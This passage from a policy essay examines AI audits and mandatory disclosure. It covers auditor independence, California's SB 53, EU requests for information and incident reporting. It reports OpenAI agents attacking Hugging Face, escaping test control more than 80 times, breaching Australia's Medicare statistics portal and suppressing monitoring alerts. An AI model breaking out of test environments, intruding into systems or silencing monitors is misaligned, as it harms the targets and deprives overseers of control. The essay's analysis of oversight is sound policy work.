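METR took no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but it depended on the company for access. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its need for good relationships with developers, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. This suggests that paying auditors from a central fund would not make them fully independent if the company could still decide whether to let them back in.

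A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and objected to the company taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge the developer's fixes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

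### What governments and companies have promised

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will show only whether each developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. California's SB 813 is closer to a regulatory market, in which the state approves private organisations to verify developers' safety work, while AB 1405 is about registering AI auditors. An order from the governor sped up both. Newsom's plan of November 2026, on which the state consulted Hadfield, goes further by having the state write the standards itself.

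The voluntary White House accord has the earliest deadline, with its six signatories due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will closely resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, except that no regulator will be able to strike off a dishonest auditor.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could learn some of what engineers know but don't write down, much as physicists learned to build the laser Collins studied by visiting one another. They could also notice changes that an annual audit would miss. But after sharing an office with the engineers for a year, they may come to see problems as the engineers do. The value of this arrangement will depend heavily on whether the company can dismiss evaluators and whether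 they can report concerns to a regulator without the company's approval.

### Capture, missing powers and too few auditors

Critics fear that auditors will come to serve the AI companies they audit instead of the public. They usually cite the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate the investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Governments have also been reluctant to change who pays. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed a law in 2002 that created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported such a rule. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives.

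Gujarat's later reform shows that a government can do it. Brundage and colleagues propose further protections, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and a public-interest body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to assume the worst, and say so, when a company refuses access without a good reason. A legal right of access would be stronger, because an auditor the company cannot shut out has less reason to stay on good terms with it.

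A second criticism is that auditors can find a problem but cannot make anyone fix it. This is true of most auditors, and one reason to keep it that way is that an auditor who ordered a company to install a particular safeguard would later have to judge her own decision. It is usually better for the auditor to report to a regulator that has the power to act. The regulator needs her full findings, since a public summary edited by the company may leave out the reason for acting. It also needs enough expertise to understand the findings.

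Auditors are scarce, but the size of the shortage depends on what the law requires. Suppose a level 2 audit takes ten people three months. Ten audits a year would then need the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. That is not many for a whole industry, but it would be hard to find 25 people who can elicit a new model's full ability, understand its training and turn down a better-paid job with its developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists from several organisations and automating routine checks. A regulator could also start with the parts of an audit that need more common skills. An experienced financial or security auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it reported and who overruled the engineers, even if she could not have designed the tests.

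## What does disclosure add?

An audit needs people who can go into a company and understand what they find there. Disclosure requires less of the state, because the developer gives information to the public or to a regulator, either by choice or under a legal mandate. In theory, the mandate may not be necessary.

### Why silence should look suspicious

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose the safety of companies' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, but cannot lie about it. If every company stays silent, buyers assume that each product is average, at 50, so all the companies above 50 gain by publishing their scores. Buyers then know that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average of the silent companies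 falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

Unravelling stops early if companies lose something by publishing. Suppose the loss is 10 points. A company that scores 20 is left with 10 if it publishes, and the silent companies below it also average 10, so it does equally well either way. Companies above 20 publish and those below stay silent. If the loss is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent. For an AI developer, the loss includes revealing trade secrets to rivals and weak points to attackers.

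Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company may also stay silent because it has nothing to publish. Suppose only half of the companies have run a safety test, and outsiders can't tell which half. A silent company may be hiding a bad score, or it may never have tested, in which case outsiders expect it to score 50. The average across all silent companies is about 41, so a company that tested and scored 35 does better by staying silent. Even if 90 percent of companies had tested, those with scores below about 24 would stay silent.

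This can reward a developer for not testing. A developer that expects to score about 30 gets 41 by staying silent whether or not it runs the test, so it can save money by skipping it. If a court might later force it to reveal the result, testing could leave it with 30 instead of 41. A developer with no idea how it will score has the opposite incentive, since it can test in secret and publish only a good result. A duty to publish results therefore works much better alongside a duty to run the tests.

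The argument also assumes that people notice silence and draw the right conclusion. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people who received no information were not suspicious enough of those who had withheld it.

### Restaurants and heart surgeons

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with their hygiene grade to display to customers. Inspectors already scored hygiene out of 100, but few diners saw the scores. A score of 90 or more now earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, and Jin and Leslie (2003) used the differences in timing to estimate the cards' effect. Scores rose by about 5 percent. A restaurant with an A took in nearly 6 percent more revenue than before the cards, and one with a C about 1 percent less. Scores improved about as much where display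 was still voluntary, which fits the theory of unravelling, since diners could guess that a restaurant showing no card had a poor grade.

Jin and Leslie also reported a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which made the cards a famous success. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked this finding with more data, and it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall. The cards clearly changed the scores and where people ate, but there is no longer good evidence that they made people healthier.

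Report cards for heart surgery had a worse side effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992. Better care can lower a surgeon's adjusted death rate, but so can turning away patients who are sicker than the adjustment shows.

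In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in states that had no report cards, using data from 1987 to 1994. They included patients who did not have surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in the sample. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier, with about 4 to 5 percent lower hospital spending in the year before surgery. The operation also became more common, mostly among healthier patients. Sick patients were more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better, but they had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and costs rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

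A developer that must publish its safety results can improve them by making the model safer, but it can often also avoid the tests the model is likely to fail, just as surgeons could avoid the patients most likely to spoil their records. Restaurants could not do this because they did not choose which part of the kitchen the inspector saw. To detect avoided tests, a regulator could copy Dranove and colleagues and examine cases the developer did not select, such as a random sample of everything its models did last month.

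### AI companies became less open

For several years, researchers have tried to embarrass AI companies into disclosing more by scoring how much they publish. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they described their training data and computing power. The companies could dispute their scores before publication. The average score was 37 out of 100, and it rose to 58 in the second edition, in May 2024. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the second edition, and some of them disclosed new information, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

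In that third edition, from December 2025, the average fell back to 40. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies such as DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what happens as a result. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The leading developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

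If customers treated silence as bad news, a company would struggle to sustain a score of 14. Customers evidently care more about what a model can do and what it costs. The index also measures only whether a company answers a question, so a company could earn a high score by publishing alarming facts.

### What developers must publish or report

Since voluntary disclosure has not unravelled in AI, the laws now require some of it.

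| Rule | What the public sees | What officials receive | Who can safely speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | People covered by the state's general labour law |
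| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce risk | Full safety documents, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | People covered by the EU's whistleblower directive |

In California, even frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must publish the reports on new models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The reports on incidents are confidential and go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of whether their internal use of a model could cause a catastrophe, according to Cal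 OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty is important because it also covers models that the company has not released.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials will rarely know a statement is false unless an insider tells them. The law therefore protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. An engineer who is not responsible for managing these risks could have no protection under SB 53 if she reported that a colleague had deleted a failed test. The governor's November plan would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according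 to CalMatters.

### California's first year

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the most serious known incident at a frontier developer, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it. At a state hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it invited.

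SB 53's definition leaves out near misses, which are the most useful incidents for a regulator that wants to prevent a catastrophe. If hundreds of agents escape from a test and nobody gets hurt, officials can learn how the escape happened before a similar one kills someone. The 48-hour deadline in Governor Newsom's plan would have made no difference here without a wider definition, but his announcement also proposes to expand which incidents companies report.

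Nobody outside the state government can yet judge the confidential reports. Cal OES will not publish its first annual summary until after 1 January 2027, and the law requires it to combine the figures and remove names. If the summary gave a total of 90 incidents at five companies, readers would not know whether each company had 18 or one company had 80.

The second figure is plausible. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state got this number from an investigation, not from SB 53's reports. It also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company disputes this account. In Associated Press'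 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson points to the detailed technical and independent reports the company published and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

So far, the published frameworks have been more useful than the incident reports. They let outsiders see that xAI had dropped its numerical limits and that Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause. But a framework mostly describes what a company plans to do. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" when the public needs verified compliance.

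A company's statements can still help a regulator after something goes wrong. In its complaint against OpenAI, the state cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and argues that the company misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. Without those assurances, the state's deception claim would have been weaker.

### The Commission's questions

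The European Commission can request information without waiting for an incident. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it used them before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests, one to developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, a report from the news agency AFP, instead describes requests to more than 30 companies about both safety and training data. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

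A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The Commission can also compare the developers' answers, so an unusually vague one should stand out. As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had announced no finding or penalty. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

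Each reply is still the developer's own description of its work, as Boeing's account of MCAS was. By May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself if a developer's information is insufficient. It is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' statements alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

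### Eighty-eight days

A breach in Australia shows how much the timing of disclosure matters. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read some internal files and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in Parliament to give a day-by-day account, from which the time before officials took the portal offline can be broken into stages.

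| Period | Days | What was happening | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | Monitoring during the test |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A reporting deadline |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Officials found the email, confirmed the flaw and closed the portal | A direct contact in government |

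OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by the second date, so the company may have found it a little earlier. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by 14 days. Even a 48-hour deadline would have brought it forward by only 27 days, less than a third of the delay. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, and a duty to report cannot make a company disclose something it has not discovered.

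OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. It had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", he said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Early reports contain mistakes and may send officials after the wrong problem, but a law can provide for a short warning at once and a full account later, as the EU's Code does.

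Faster detection seems to have helped more than faster paperwork. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training tests in real time, which had let it alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also supported mandatory disclosure of incidents because it would give companies clear expectations.

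The Australian government handled the warning slowly as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. The agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. A government may want to keep an embarrassing breach quiet as much as the company does.

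Still, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. The disclosure gave officials information that their own monitoring had missed and that no test of a finished model would have shown.

### Public or confidential?

Publishing everything immediately would sometimes be dangerous. If OpenAI had posted the details of the Medicare flaw on 12 August, anyone could have exploited it while the portal was still online. Publishing a full description of a jailbreak could likewise help people misuse it. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator, since a company can share its training methods in confidence, although it must then trust the government to protect them from spies and rivals.

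Confidential reports can be franker than public ones, but they help only if their readers understand them. Cal OES spends much of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes, though it has begun to hire people who know about AI, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53. The office may share incident reports with legislators and other agencies, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes that it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A cautious official could easily withhold a report even when an expert elsewhere in government would have spotted the problem.

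Publication brings in more readers, including critics nobody had to appoint. Some on LessWrong found serious weaknesses in xAI's framework within weeks. But the public can do less with this information than with a restaurant's hygiene grade. Diners protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, while avoiding a model that might help someone start a pandemic protects no one unless the lost sales change what the developer does.

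A sensible approach is to tell the victims first, give the regulator full details, and publish an account of what happened once the flaw is fixed. The public account can leave out the steps an attacker would need, but it should name the company, because anonymous totals put little pressure on any developer and make it hard for outsiders to check the account.

However, a developer's disclosures can be used against it. California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The state has good reason to use such evidence, but other companies may decide to investigate less or write less down, much as one would expect from Dye's model.

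Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, is a partial answer. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives its penalties if the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it promptly, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. A similar system for AI could help engineers report a model's escape from a test environment before it leads to an attack. Extending the same forgiveness to companies would be much riskier, because they could use a prompt report to avoid punishment for a deliberate shortcut.

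### Before there is a target

Disclosure is most valuable to a regulator that does not yet know what to require. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that if current safety tests were worthless, governments would have a reason not to impose detailed safety requirements, but they could still make developers carry out analyses and report on them. The paper suggests asking simple questions, such as how much a company spends on cybersecurity, how many chips it uses for training and how it protects whistleblowers.

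Suppose five developers report that skilled testers attacked their latest models for 100, 400, 500, 900 and 2,000 hours before release. The regulator now knows that 400 hours is practical for four of the five, and it can ask the first company why it stopped at 100, though it still doesn't know how many hours are enough. If the developers also report when the testers found each serious flaw, the regulator can see whether they were still finding new ones in the last few hundred hours. It could not have learned this from a published promise to "test thoroughly".

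Such comparisons work only if the companies count the same things. Suppose one developer reviews 2 billion runs of its agents and finds 80 escapes, while another reviews 100 million and finds 10. The first has reported eight times as many incidents but has the lower rate, at 1 in 25 million runs compared with 1 in 10 million. A regulator that looked only at the totals would punish the developer that had reviewed more runs. It should therefore ask each company how many runs it examined and how it searched them, as well as what it found.

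Disclosure will not convey developers' tacit knowledge to the regulator, and a company can omit whatever the regulator does not ask about. Developers may also understate their practices if they expect the regulator to turn what they report into next year's minimum requirements. Still, reading a few dozen honest incident reports will help the regulator's staff ask better questions and decide which tests to require first.
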